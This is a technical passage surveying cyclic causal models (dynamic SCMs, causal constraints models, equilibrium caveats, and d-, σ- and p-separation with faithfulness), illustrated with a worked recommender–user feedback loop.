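Platforms rarely hold a variable constant forever. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends the construction to interventions that vary over time. In a dynamic SCM, a variable's value is its whole long-run trajectory, and a structural equation gives the effect's trajectory as a function of its causes' trajectories.

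Suppose the platform makes content rise and fall as $A(t) = \alpha\cos(\omega t)$. Whatever the user's interest was at the start, it approaches

$$S(t) = U_S + \frac{0.8\,\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2}}\cos(\omega t - \arctan\omega).$$

If the cycle takes a week, interest swings by 0.60 for each unit of swing in content and lags behind it by about 0.8 days. If the cycle takes a day, interest swings by only 0.13. As the cycle gets slower, the response approaches the equilibrium model's value of 0.8, so the model predicts the effects of changes well when they are slow compared with the time the user takes to adjust.

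The modeller first chooses a set of trajectories, which must contain the system's responses as well as the interventions, so it may have to be larger than the set of interventions of interest. Rubenstein and colleagues use the example of a row of weights joined by springs. If somebody moves a weight's two neighbours back and forth at different frequencies, the weight follows a sum of two waves, so a set containing only single waves is too small. They allow sums of infinitely many waves instead. A dynamic SCM is exact about the long run for the interventions it covers, but it leaves out how the system gets there. An unrolled model can handle any intervention, but it only approximates a continuous process.

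One of their theorems needs an extra condition. The theorem is that if each variable settles when the others follow permitted trajectories, the whole system settles if and only if the SCM has a unique solution. The recommender with $a = 2$ is a counterexample, even if only constant trajectories are permitted. Each variable settles when the other is held, and the SCM has a unique solution, but the loop diverges when neither variable is held. The proof shows that the system can follow the SCM's solution, but not that other starting points lead to it. Mooij and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming stability separately.

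### Three variances from one loop

The differential equations keep each user's disturbances constant while the loop settles, whereas the unrolled chain draws new ones every day. The two models therefore produce different data, even though their cyclic equations look the same.

Take constant disturbances first. They might represent lasting differences between users, such as their friends or their jobs. Once everybody's loop has settled, $S = (U_S + 0.8U_A)/0.6$, and since the disturbances are independent with variance 1, the variance of interest across users is

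$$\frac{1 + 0.8^2}{0.6^2} = \frac{1.64}{0.36} \approx 4.56.$$

With fresh disturbances every day, substituting the recommender's equation into the user's gives

$$S_{t+1} = 0.4S_t + 0.8U_{A,t} + U_{S,t+1}.$$

In the long run, interest has the same variance $v$ every day. The three terms on the right are independent, so $v = 0.16v + 1.64$ and $v = 1.64/0.84 \approx 1.95$. The variance is smaller because a disturbance that lasts only one day cannot build up around the loop.

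For averages over $T$ days, add up the daily equation and divide by $T$. Writing bars for averages,

$$\bar S = 0.4\bar S + 0.8\bar U_A + \bar U_S + \frac{S_1 - S_{T+1}}{T}.$$

The last term comes from the ends of the window and shrinks faster than the noise as $T$ grows. Dropping it gives $\bar S \approx (\bar U_S + 0.8\bar U_A)/0.6$, which is the solution of the cyclic equations with averaged disturbances. Each averaged disturbance has variance $1/T$, so $\bar S$ has a variance of about $4.56/T$. This approximation gives a variance of 0.65 for a week, compared with the exact value of 0.56, and 0.152 for thirty days, compared with 0.147.

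| Data | Variance of interest | Correlation of interest with content | Effect on interest of holding content one unit higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled users, constant disturbances | 4.56 | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| Daily values, fresh disturbances | 1.95 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| Averages over a long window of T days | about 4.56/T | about 0.91 | about 0.8 |

The cyclic equations correctly predict the effect of holding content fixed in every case, but they misdescribe the daily data that the loop produces without intervention. In the cyclic model, regressing interest on content gives a slope of 1.04, which is 0.24 above the true effect of 0.80. In the daily data, regressing interest on same-day content gives 0.66. An analyst who assumed the cyclic model and subtracted 0.24 from that slope would get 0.42, about half the true effect.

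### When the starting point matters

The systems discussed so far either settle at a single equilibrium or never settle. Others settle at an equilibrium that depends on where they start, and there may be no adequate SCM for these systems.

The recommender becomes such a system at $ab = 1$. Let $a = 1.25$ and $b = 0.8$, with no disturbances. Then the rates of change of $1.25S$ and $A$ always cancel, so $1.25S + A$ stays constant. A user who starts with interest 1 and no content ends up at $S = 0.5$ and $A = 0.625$, and one who starts with twice the interest ends up with twice as much of both. The structural equations reduce to $S = 0.8A$ and $A = 1.25S$, which are the same equation, so they allow all of these resting points but do not determine which one the system reaches.

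Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, prove that no SCM on the same variables can repair this in a basic enzyme reaction. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and binds to free enzyme, forming a complex. The complex either splits back into substrate and enzyme or turns into product and releases the enzyme. The product drains away. Every enzyme molecule is either free or bound, so the total amount never changes. With the paper's simulation rates, the complex settles at about 0.36, while the substrate settles at 0.8 if the total amount of enzyme is 1 and at 0.31 if it is 2.

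The proof uses experiments that hold three of the four concentrations fixed. The fourth then settles at a value that does not depend on the starting amounts, and this value determines its structural equation. An SCM that predicts all four experiments correctly must therefore contain four particular equations. But without interventions, these equations have many solutions, one for each total amount of enzyme, and the total does not appear in the equations.

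An intervention can change which equilibrium quantities depend on the starting amounts. Holding the substrate fixed makes the complex depend on them, which it did not before. Holding the free enzyme fixed removes the substrate's dependence on them. Holding the complex at anything other than its natural level leaves no equilibrium, because substrate flows in at a different rate than the reaction uses it up.

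The proposed remedy is a causal constraints model. It consists of equations, each with a list of the interventions under which it holds. A structural equation is the special case that holds unless somebody intervenes on its own variable. For the recommender at $ab = 1$, there are three constraints:

- $S = 0.8A$ holds unless somebody sets $S$.
- $A = 1.25S$ holds unless somebody sets $A$.
- $1.25S + A$ equals its starting value as long as nobody sets either.

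Together they give the correct resting point with or without interventions. For the enzyme, the constraint on the total holds unless an intervention sets the free enzyme or the complex.

A causal constraints model can also represent a system that never settles. In the standard predator-prey model, the two populations cycle forever around an equilibrium, and the size of the cycle depends on their starting numbers. The structural equations have that equilibrium as a solution even though the populations do not approach it. The causal constraints model adds the constraint that a certain quantity keeps its starting value throughout the cycle, which rules out the equilibrium unless the populations start there.

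Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for any system whose differential equations have a unique solution over time. The general proof is of little practical help because it uses a separate constraint for every set of variables that someone might intervene on. A compact model requires finding the conserved quantities. The framework also had no graphs when it was published. A causal constraints model is not always necessary. If nobody can intervene on the complex, an ordinary SCM completely describes the other three concentrations, with the starting amount of enzyme as a disturbance.

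### Holding a variable and letting go of it

Predicting interventions can also be difficult when the equilibrium is unique. *Intervening and Letting Go* (Weinberger, 2021) discusses systems that have two incompatible equilibrium models, one for when somebody holds a certain variable fixed and another for when they let it vary.

Weinberger's main example is a gas, whose pressure times its volume is proportional to its temperature. This law does not determine what causes what. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, proposed in 1953 that the order in which a system's equations can be solved gives the direction of causation. In a sealed container of fixed size, standing in a heat bath, volume and temperature each have their own equation. These can be solved first and then used to work out the pressure, so volume and temperature are causes of pressure. If the lid is instead a movable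 piston with a weight on it, the weight fixes the pressure at equilibrium and the volume is solved for last, so pressure is a cause of volume.

In 1994, Yumi Iwasaki and Simon extended this causal ordering to systems that are still changing. Their equilibration operator turns a dynamic model into an equilibrium model in three steps: set a variable's rates of change to zero, delete the equations that determined the variable and those rates, and work out the causal ordering again from the remaining equations. In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) compared this operator with the do-operator and proved that the order of applying them can change the result.

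Suppose the weight keeps the pressure at 2 and the temperature is such that pressure times volume is 10, so the volume is 5. Somebody then pins the piston at a volume of 2.5. If we fix the volume in the dynamic model and then let the rest settle, we correctly predict a pressure of 4. If we equilibrate first, we get the graph in which the weight determines the pressure and the pressure affects the volume. Removing the arrows into volume then leaves the pressure at 2. This prediction is wrong because the pin stops the feedback that made the pressure match the weight.

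A recommender can behave like the piston. Suppose the platform adjusts content until interest reaches a target of 1, with $dA/dt = 1 - S$, while the user's equation stays as before. Interest then settles at 1 whatever the user's disturbance $U_S$, which engineers and biologists call perfect adaptation. In the causal ordering, the target determines interest, and interest and $U_S$ determine content. If content were held at 2, interest would settle at $1.6 + U_S$, but this graph implies that it would stay at 1.

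The labels that Mooij and colleagues attach to their equations prevent this mistake. The equation $0 = 1 - S$ comes from content's rate of change, so an intervention on content replaces that equation and leaves the user's equation in force. Causal ordering assigns the equation to interest because it does not take into account where the equation came from. Their stability conditions also show that the system is risky. If somebody held interest at 2, the platform would keep cutting content forever, so content has no structural equation.

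Dash and Druzdzel (2001) argued that causal inference needs what they call the manipulation postulate, under which an intervention may remove arrows into its target variable but must leave the rest of the graph unchanged. They proved that every model in a certain class of equilibrium models violates this postulate and has variables whose manipulation leaves the system without an equilibrium. Dash concluded that researchers should distrust such models, including those learned from equilibrium data.

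Weinberger rejects the postulate. The model of the movable piston does not predict what happens when somebody inserts the pin, but the model of the fixed container also fails when somebody removes it. Only the first failure counts as a false prediction about an intervention, because the standard formalism has an operator for holding a variable fixed but none for releasing it. Weinberger holds that each model is correct for its own situation, and that the dynamic model shows which situation a given equilibrium model describes.

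Weinberger discusses at length a weak point in this defence. The movable-piston model is causal only if it is possible to intervene on the pressure. Adding a weight changes the equilibrium pressure, but before the gas reaches equilibrium the weight compresses it, so the weight seems to affect pressure through volume. Weinberger's answer is to intervene on the relation between pressure and volume instead. With the weight fixed, changing the temperature changes the volume but not the equilibrium pressure, which suggests that volume is the effect.

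The argument that neither model is simply wrong seems right, but it is of little help to someone who wants to use a graph learned from equilibrium data, because the graph doesn't show which variables one must not hold fixed. Weinberger acknowledges this practical limitation.

### Discrete loops as Markov chains

All these approaches look for values at which the system stops changing. *Cyclic Causal Models with Discrete Variables* (Poole and Crowley, 2013) argues that when variables have only a few possible values, it often makes more sense to look for a distribution that stays the same while the values keep changing.

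Cycles between discrete variables can conflict with independent disturbances. Suppose a recommender shows a topic with probability 0.9 if the user is interested and 0.2 if not, and the user is interested with probability 0.7 if the topic appears and 0.3 if it does not. To write this as an SCM, one draws at random how each side would respond to either value of the other. With probability $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.3$, or 6.5%, the recommender shows the topic exactly when the user is interested, but the user is interested exactly when the topic does not appear, so the equations have no solution. They also have no solution when both responses are reversed, which has probability 1%. These contradictory draws would need to have probability zero, which is impossible if the disturbances are independent and no response is certain. The argument does not carry over to continuous variables,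 where single contradictory points can have probability zero.

Poole and Crowley instead let the two sides take turns. This gives a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and the model's meaning is the chain's stationary distribution, the one that further turns leave unchanged. Here it satisfies

$$P(A) = 0.9P(S) + 0.2(1 - P(S)), \qquad P(S) = 0.7P(A) + 0.3(1 - P(A)),$$

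where $P(A)$ is the probability that the topic appears and $P(S)$ the probability that the user is interested. The solution is $P(A) \approx 0.57$ and $P(S) \approx 0.53$. An intervention replaces one side's rule with a constant, and one works out the new stationary distribution. Even the deterministic contrary user, whose equations have no solution, now has an answer, which is to be interested half the time.

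However, the causal probabilities do not determine the joint distribution. Interest and content agree 85% of the time if we record them just after the recommender has moved, but 70% of the time if we record them just after the user has moved. Poole and Crowley derive a bound on such differences for any third variable that depends on the two. The bound is twice the gap between the probabilities of the two contradictory draws, divided by a number that here equals 0.72. It comes to 15 percentage points, which equals the difference between 85% and 70%. In one of their own examples, a third variable has probability 0.82 under one order and 0.18 under the other.

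The update order can matter even for single variables when several loops interact. Poole and Crowley simulated a map of 12 locations, each depending on its neighbours in the same way. Four locations had equivalent positions, so their probabilities should have been equal, but all four were equal in only 29% of the update orders they tried.

The linear recommender also has a stationary distribution, the one with variance 1.95. Here too, the correlation between interest and content depends on who moved last. It is 0.57 just after the recommender responds and 0.70 just after the user does. For disturbances that change with every turn of the loop, the stationary reading fits better than the equilibrium one, but the modeller has to know the order of the turns, which the cyclic graph does not show.

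## Which independences does a cyclic graph imply?

A researcher who has only records of a system, without experiments or a model of its dynamics, can still test a causal graph by checking whether the independences it implies hold in the data. Two variables are independent if the value of one carries no information about the other, and conditionally independent if this is true among cases that share the same values of some further variables. A Markov property guarantees that every independence read off the graph by a given rule holds in the data. For acyclic graphs, the standard rule is d-separation. Some cyclic models also obey d-separation, but others violate it, including a simple modification of the recommender.

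### Chains, forks and colliders

A path is a sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It can pass through a variable in three ways. The first is a chain, such as $S_1 \to A_1 \to S_2$ in the unrolled recommender. Monday's interest and Tuesday's interest have a long-run correlation of 0.4, but they are independent among users who saw the same content on Monday. The second is a fork, in which both arrows point away from the middle variable. If Monday's content affects both Monday's advertising revenue and Tuesday's interest, then the revenue and the interest are correlated, but they are independent given the content.

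In a collider, both arrows point into the middle variable. For example, Tuesday's interest depends on Monday's content and on conversations with friends, and these two causes are independent. But among users with the same high interest on Tuesday, those who saw little content on Monday have probably heard about the topic from friends. Conditioning on a collider therefore makes its causes dependent, and so does conditioning on one of its effects, such as Tuesday's watch time.

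The definition of d-separation combines these cases. A set of variables $C$ blocks a path if the path contains

- a chain or fork whose middle variable is in $C$, or
- a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in $C$.

Two variables are d-separated given $C$ if $C$ blocks every path between them. In an acyclic SCM with independent disturbances, d-separated variables are independent given $C$. If two variables are not d-separated given $C$, they are dependent given $C$ in at least one model with the same graph, but not necessarily in every such model. Faithfulness is the assumption that variables in the data at hand are conditionally independent only if they are d-separated.

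### A loop with variable gains

In the running example, the numbers 0.5 and 0.8 are gains: they measure how strongly the recommender and the user respond to each other. Suppose the gains differ from user to user and a researcher has measured them. Let $X_A$ be the recommender's gain and $X_S$ the user's, both between 0 and 0.9, so that

$$A = X_A S + U_A, \qquad S = X_S A + U_S.$$

The gains are independent of each other and of the disturbances, which have standard normal distributions. Since $X_A X_S$ is at most 0.81, the loop always has exactly one solution, and the model is a simple SCM.

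The graph is $X_A \to A \rightleftarrows S \leftarrow X_S$. It has two paths between the gains, because there are two arrows between $A$ and $S$:

$$X_A \to A \to S \leftarrow X_S, \qquad X_A \to A \leftarrow S \leftarrow X_S.$$

Conditioning on both $A$ and $S$ blocks the first path at $A$ and the second at $S$, because each is the middle of a chain on its path. The gains are therefore d-separated given $A$ and $S$, and should be independent among users with the same content and interest.

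They are not. For given gains, the disturbances that produce particular values of $A$ and $S$ are $U_A = A - X_A S$ and $U_S = S - X_S A$. Changing variables from the disturbances to $A$ and $S$ multiplies the density by the determinant

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -X_A \\ -X_S & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - X_A X_S.$$

With $\varphi$ for the normal density, Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(X_A, X_S \mid A, S) \propto \big[p(X_A)\,\varphi(A - X_A S)\big]\,\big[p(X_S)\,\varphi(S - X_S A)\big]\,(1 - X_A X_S).$$

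Independence requires the right-hand side to be a function of $X_A$ times a function of $X_S$. The two brackets have this form once $A$ and $S$ are fixed, but the last factor does not. Raising $X_S$ from 0 to 0.9 leaves that factor at 1 if $X_A = 0$ but reduces it to 0.19 if $X_A = 0.9$.

The dependence can be strong. Suppose each gain is 0 or 0.9 with equal probability, and consider users whose content and interest are both exactly average, $A = S = 0$. Half of those with $X_S = 0$ have a recommender with the high gain, compared with $0.19/1.19$, or 16%, of those with $X_S = 0.9$. Two high gains together amplify every disturbance, so such pairs are rarely near the average.

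An analyst who relied on d-separation would probably misread this pattern. The gains are correlated among similar users, and nothing in the graph explains the correlation, so the analyst might conclude that the platform chooses its gain based on the user's gain.

### When d-separation still holds

Now let $X_A$ and $X_S$ shift the levels of content and interest instead of setting the gains:

$$A = 0.5S + X_A + U_A, \qquad S = 0.8A + X_S + U_S.$$

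The graph is the same, but the determinant is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ for every user. A constant does not affect whether the density factorises, so $X_A$ and $X_S$ are independent given $A$ and $S$, as d-separation implies.

In *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* (1995), Spirtes proved that d-separation is valid for all linear models with fixed coefficients and independent disturbances, cyclic or not. When the disturbances have densities, this holds for the same reason as here, which is that the joint density is a product of one factor per variable, each involving only that variable and its direct causes, times the constant $|\det(I - B)|$, where $B$ is the matrix of coefficients.

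Even linear loops lose the local Markov property, by which each variable in an acyclic model is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. In the linear loop above, the direct causes of $S$ are $A$ and $X_S$. If $X_A$ has variance 1 and all distributions are normal, $S$ still has a correlation of $-0.32$ with $X_A$ given these causes, because when the content is known, a higher $X_A$ means that less of it came from interest. Spirtes also reports that no acyclic graph, even one with extra variables, implies exactly the same independences as this cyclic one in linear models.

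D-separation can fail even when nothing outside the system varies the gains. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models* uses a ring of four variables, in which each equals $\tanh(0.9x + 0.5)$ plus noise, where $x$ is the previous variable in the ring. D-separation implies that opposite variables are independent given the other two, but they are dependent. The gain of each link is the slope of the tanh curve, which changes with $x$. The determinant is 1 minus the product of the four slopes, so it makes opposite variables dependent just as $1 - X_A X_S$ makes the gains dependent.

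This problem does not arise for discrete variables, which have no densities to stretch. Pearl and Dechter (1996), in *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, claimed that d-separation is valid for discrete feedback systems whenever the disturbances uniquely determine all the variables. Neal (2000), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, found a counterexample.

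A slightly simplified version has two fair coins, $C$ and $D$, which each take the value 0 or 1. Two other variables copy each other, $P = Q$ and $Q = P$, so on their own they could both be 0 or both be 1. A second loop of two variables takes $P$, $C$ and $D$ as inputs. If the sum of the inputs is even, both variables in the loop are 0. If the sum is odd, the first must equal the second and the second must be the opposite of the first, which is impossible. So the whole system has exactly one solution for each outcome of the coin tosses, with $P = 1$ when exactly one coin shows 1.

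Given $P$, either coin determines the other. Yet $C$ and $D$ are d-separated given $P$, because every path between them runs through a collider in the second loop, and $P$ is not a descendant of that loop. The second loop affects $P$ against the direction of the arrows by ruling out one of $P$'s two possible values. Pearl's suggested fix, reported by Neal, is to require that some scheme of updating the variables, one after another or all at once, leads to the solution from any starting point. Bongers and colleagues give a condition that is easier to check: d-separation is valid for discrete variables if each loop has a unique solution for any values of its inputs. The pair $P$ and $Q$ violates this condition, but every simple SCM satisfies it.

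### σ-separation

Most real loops are neither exactly linear nor discrete. For these, Forré and Mooij's *Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2017) proposes a stricter rule, σ-separation, which relies on the graph's strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a maximal set of variables that can all reach one another along the arrows. In the gain example, the components are $\{A, S\}$, $\{X_A\}$ and $\{X_S\}$.

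Colliders work as before, but the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks a path only if it is in $C$ and at least one of its outgoing arrows on the path leads to a different component. On the path $X_A \to A \to S \leftarrow X_S$, the arrow out of $A$ stays inside $\{A, S\}$, so conditioning on $A$ no longer blocks the path, and conditioning on the collider $S$ opens it. The gains are therefore not σ-separated given $A$ and $S$, which is consistent with the dependence calculated above. Without conditioning, colliders block both paths, so the gains are σ-separated and independent.

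How the loop settles helps to explain the exception. The observed $A$ and $S$ are final values, and nobody recorded the many values that came before them. Early content depended on $X_A$ and influenced later interest, which also depended on $X_S$, so later interest is a collider. The final values are among its effects, so conditioning on them opens a path between the gains $X_A$ and $X_S$. The final content cannot block this path, which runs through the early content instead. In the linear model with fixed coefficients, these dependences happen to cancel.

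Conditioning on a node in a loop blocks any path that leaves the loop by an arrow from that node, as it would in an acyclic graph. If watch time is $W = S + U_W$, then $W$ is σ-separated from $X_A$ given $S$, because every path from $X_A$ to $W$ leaves the loop at $S$.

In any simple SCM, σ-separated variables are conditionally independent. Bongers and colleagues show that this also holds after an intervention, once we remove the arrows into the variable that was set. Setting content breaks the loop, so $A$ and $S$ no longer share a component and $X_A$ has no arrows left. $X_A$ is then independent of $X_S$ given $S$, which we can check from the equation $S = X_S\alpha + U_S$, where $X_A$ does not appear.

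Variables that are σ-separated are always d-separated, but not the reverse, so σ-separation never implies more independences than d-separation. In the linear loop, it fails to imply an independence that does hold, between $X_A$ and $X_S$ given $A$ and $S$. Missing such an independence seems acceptable when the form of the equations is unknown.

### Removing the cycle from the graph

It is possible to turn a cyclic graph into an acyclic one that implies the same independences. Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, describe this construction, called acyclification, which builds on earlier work by Spirtes and by Forré and Mooij. It has two steps:

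- Copy every arrow that enters a component from outside, so that it points to all the component's members.
- Replace the arrows inside the component by links between all pairs of members, without creating a cycle. A link can be an ordinary arrow or a double-headed one, which stands for a hidden common cause.

In the gain example, the first step adds $X_A \to S$ and $X_S \to A$. The second step replaces the two arrows between $A$ and $S$ with a single arrow, such as $A \to S$. Both $A$ and $S$ are now colliders between the gains, so the gains are d-separated without conditioning but not when we condition on $A$ and $S$. In general, two sets of variables are σ-separated in the cyclic graph exactly when they are d-separated in any of its acyclifications.

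Solving the loop shows where the new arrows come from:

$$A = \frac{U_A + X_A U_S}{1 - X_A X_S}, \qquad S = \frac{U_S + X_S U_A}{1 - X_A X_S}.$$

Solving the equations gives each variable as a function of both gains and both disturbances. The solved equations contain no cycle, so the ordinary theorem for acyclic models applies to them.

The two graphs describe the same data but differ in what they imply about interventions. If somebody holds content fixed, the recommender's gain $X_A$ has no effect on interest $S$ in the real loop, but the acyclic graph still has an arrow from $X_A$ to $S$. Mooij and Claassen therefore call the acyclic graph's additional arrows "spurious" and give them no causal meaning.

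The construction lets researchers reuse theorems about acyclic graphs. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) converts a cyclic graph into its acyclifications, applies known results to them and transfers the conclusions to the original graph. It shows that the cyclic graph and its acyclifications have the same Markov blankets. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of variables that, when conditioned on, makes it independent of all the others. For the recommender's gain $X_A$, d-separation in the cyclic graph would give $\{A, S\}$, but the correct blanket also contains the user's gain $X_S$, so someone inferring $X_A$ from the other variables should include $X_S$.

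### Loops without unique solutions

Neither rule covers models in which some disturbances allow several solutions or none. Ferradini and colleagues' method is to cut the loop and guess a value. For variables with finitely many values, they apply this method to the graph itself to get a rule called p-separation. The "p" stands for post-selection, which means keeping only the runs in which the guess is correct.

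To cut the gain graph at $A$, one adds a node $R$ for the guess and lets it take over the arrow from $A$ to $S$. A test node $T$, with arrows from both $A$ and $R$, records whether the two agree. The result is acyclic:

$$R \to S \to A \to T \leftarrow R, \qquad X_A \to A, \qquad X_S \to S,$$

where both occurrences of $R$ are the same node. Keeping the successful runs means conditioning on $T$. Two sets of variables are p-separated given $C$ if there is at least one way of cutting the graph for which they are d-separated given $C$ together with all the test nodes.

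Here $A$ is a collider on the path $X_A \to A \leftarrow S \leftarrow X_S$, and $T$ is its descendant, so conditioning on $T$ connects the gains. This happens however the loop is cut, and the gains are not p-separated even without conditioning on $A$ or $S$. This explains the binary example in which two independent inputs became perfectly correlated because the loop had no solution when they differed. Conditioning on $A$ and $S$ as well blocks every path, so the gains are then p-separated.

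The definition requires only one suitable cut because unnecessary cuts can add misleading connections. An acyclic graph needs no cuts, so p-separation is the same as d-separation there. Ferradini and colleagues prove that p-separated variables are conditionally independent in every finite model that has a solution with positive probability. They also prove that if two sets are not p-separated, they are dependent in some finite model with that graph. *Cyclic quantum causal modelling with a graph separation theorem* (Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini, 2025) extends both results to finite-dimensional quantum systems.

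The rules disagree about the gain graph:

| Rule | Models for which it is valid | Implies that the gains are independent? | Implies that they are independent given A and S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-separation | Acyclic models; uniquely solvable linear models whose disturbances have a density; discrete models in which each component has a unique solution | Yes | Yes |
| σ-separation | All simple SCMs | Yes | No |
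| p-separation | Models with finitely many values per variable and a positive probability of a solution | No | Yes |

The recommender with variable gains is a simple SCM with continuous variables, so only σ-separation can be relied on to imply independences in it. The p-separation theorem does not apply, because a random guess has zero probability of exactly matching a continuous variable. Rounding content and interest to a grid would not necessarily help, since Neal warns that making a continuous loop discrete can leave it with no solution or several.

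### Hidden variables and large graphs

Datasets seldom include every relevant variable, and they often cover only a selected group, such as users who stayed on the platform. For acyclic models, researchers summarise the independences among the recorded variables in a maximal ancestral graph, which has at most one edge between any two variables. *σ-Maximal Ancestral Graphs* (Yao and Mooij, 2025) extends these graphs to cyclic models.

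In these graphs, two variables share an edge if no set of other recorded variables σ-separates them within the selected group. An arrowhead at a variable means that the variable affects neither the one at the other end nor the selection. A plain end means that the variable affects the other variable, the selection, or both, directly or indirectly. A line without arrowheads can therefore represent a loop, but it can also mean that both variables influence who is selected into the data.

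For the gain example without selection, the graph has arrows from each gain to both $A$ and $S$, and a plain line between $A$ and $S$. The arrowheads show that neither content nor interest affects selection, so the line must represent a loop. If the researcher had not recorded the gains, the graph would have only the line, and selection could explain it as well as a loop could.

Yao and Mooij also give a rule for reading σ-separations directly from these graphs. The rule resembles d-separation but also blocks any path on which an arrowhead meets a plain line, so the path $X_A \to A - S \leftarrow X_S$ does not connect the gains when we condition on neither $A$ nor $S$. An earlier proposal for cyclic graphs could not handle hidden or selection variables, and it was unclear how to read separations from it.

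*Algorithmics for Graphical Separation Criteria* (Chavira-Flores, Weichwald and Henckel, 2026) provides R and Python code that tests σ-separation and several other rules, which are tedious to check by hand even in small graphs. The program starts from one set of variables and follows every path that the conditioning set leaves open, recording the direction in which it enters each node. Testing d-separation this way takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of arrows. Testing σ-separation takes longer in the worst case, by a factor of the number of nodes, because the program also has to check whether neighbouring variables belong to the same component.

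On a laptop, with 4,096 variables and few arrows, a d-separation test took 0.7 milliseconds on average and a σ-separation test took 92 milliseconds. With many arrows, the times were 82 milliseconds and 28 seconds. The σ-separation test could be too slow for a program that runs thousands of tests, but it is slower because the software framework cannot store component labels. The paper suggests that extending the framework would allow a linear-time test for σ-separation too.

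## Which faithfulness assumptions survive feedback?

The separation rules let us derive independences in the data from a graph. Learning the graph from data requires the reverse inference, which a Markov property alone doesn't allow. For example, a graph with an arrow between every two variables implies no independences, so no dataset can contradict it. Faithfulness is the further assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Under this assumption, if two variables are independent, the graph cannot have an arrow between them.

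*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2026) gives three examples of how faithfulness can fail. Two causal paths may cancel, as when opening a window causes a thermostat to turn up the heating just enough to offset the cold air. A common cause may be constant, so its effects do not vary together. Or one variable may be an exact copy of another, so conditioning on the copy blocks the same paths as conditioning on the original.

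Cancellation can also happen in the recommender's loop. The covariance of content and interest is proportional to $a + b$ when both disturbances have variance 1. With $b = 0.8$, it is zero if $a = -0.8$. The recommender then cuts back whatever the user likes exactly as strongly as content raises the user's interest. If the disturbances are normal, content and interest are then independent, even though each directly causes the other. A program that assumed faithfulness would draw no arrow between them.

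### Faithful to which rule?

In a cyclic graph, what faithfulness requires depends on the separation criterion. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) calls a distribution d-faithful if each of its conditional independences corresponds to a d-separation in the graph, and σ-faithful if each corresponds to a σ-separation. Since σ-separated variables are always d-separated, σ-faithfulness is the stronger assumption. It is equivalent to ordinary faithfulness to the graph's acyclification, a construction that Mooij and Claassen trace to the "collapsed graph" of Spirtes.

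Linear loops can violate σ-faithfulness. For example, in the loop where $X_A$ and $X_S$ shift the levels of content and interest, $X_A$ and $X_S$ are independent given $A$ and $S$, but σ-separation does not imply this independence. The independence holds for any coefficients that give the loop a unique solution, so it does not require a coincidental cancellation.

No graph is σ-faithful to such data unless the coefficients happen to cancel. $X_A$ and $X_S$ are independent without conditioning, and each depends on both $A$ and $S$ whatever else one conditions on. An acyclification would therefore need $A$ to be a collider between $X_A$ and $X_S$, but then conditioning on $A$ and $S$ would make them dependent, which it does not do in these data. Ferradini and colleagues describe a similar case with finite-valued variables. In one four-variable cyclic graph, two pairs of variables are conditionally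 independent in every model their framework covers, although σ-separation implies neither independence.

In the loop with variable gains, by contrast, d-separation implies an independence that does not hold. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij consider σ-faithfulness the natural choice for cyclic models that are neither linear nor discrete.

*A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs* (Richardson, 1996) assumes that variables are independent if and only if they are d-separated. According to Mooij and Claassen, Richardson also devised a version for nonlinear loops, which assumes only that σ-separated variables are independent and that independent variables are d-separated. These assumptions seem the safest when the form of the equations is unknown, since they fit both the linear loop and the loop with variable gains, though they leave more graphs compatible with the same data.

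### How often does faithfulness hold?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. For acyclic linear models with normal disturbances, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved in 1993 that coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution give a faithful model with probability one. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved the same for acyclic models with discrete variables. These results hold because each dependence is measured by a polynomial in the model's parameters, and a polynomial that is nonzero for one choice of parameters is nonzero for almost all of them. For the recommender, the polynomial is $a + b$, which is zero only on the line $a = -b$.

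Boeken and colleagues extend this to all acyclic models with a given graph, whatever the form of the equations. There is no standard way to draw an arbitrary distribution at random, so they use a different notion of "typical" and prove that the faithful distributions form an open and dense set. Dense means that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. Open means that all distributions close enough to a faithful one are also faithful. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

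To prove density, they start from an unfaithful model and mix in a small share λ of a model that has the missing dependence, separately for each variable. The strength of the dependence is then a polynomial in λ that isn't zero everywhere, so it has finitely many roots and cannot be zero for every small λ. They also prove that unfaithful parameters have probability zero in conditional exponential families, a broad class of parametric models, provided the class is sufficiently regular and contains at least one faithful model.

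An open and dense set can still be fairly small. For example, an interval of length 1 has an open, dense subset with a total length of 1/2. Near-cancellation is a more practical difficulty. With records of 1,000 users, a correlation smaller than about 0.06 is hard to distinguish from zero. In the recommender's loop with $b = 0.8$, the correlation is this small for any $a$ between about −0.9 and −0.7, not only at −0.8. Researchers therefore sometimes assume strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence to exceed some minimum strength. But Boeken and colleagues cite a 2013 result that parameters violating this condition have positive probability, and *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) warns that most models come close enough to a violation to make test results unstable.

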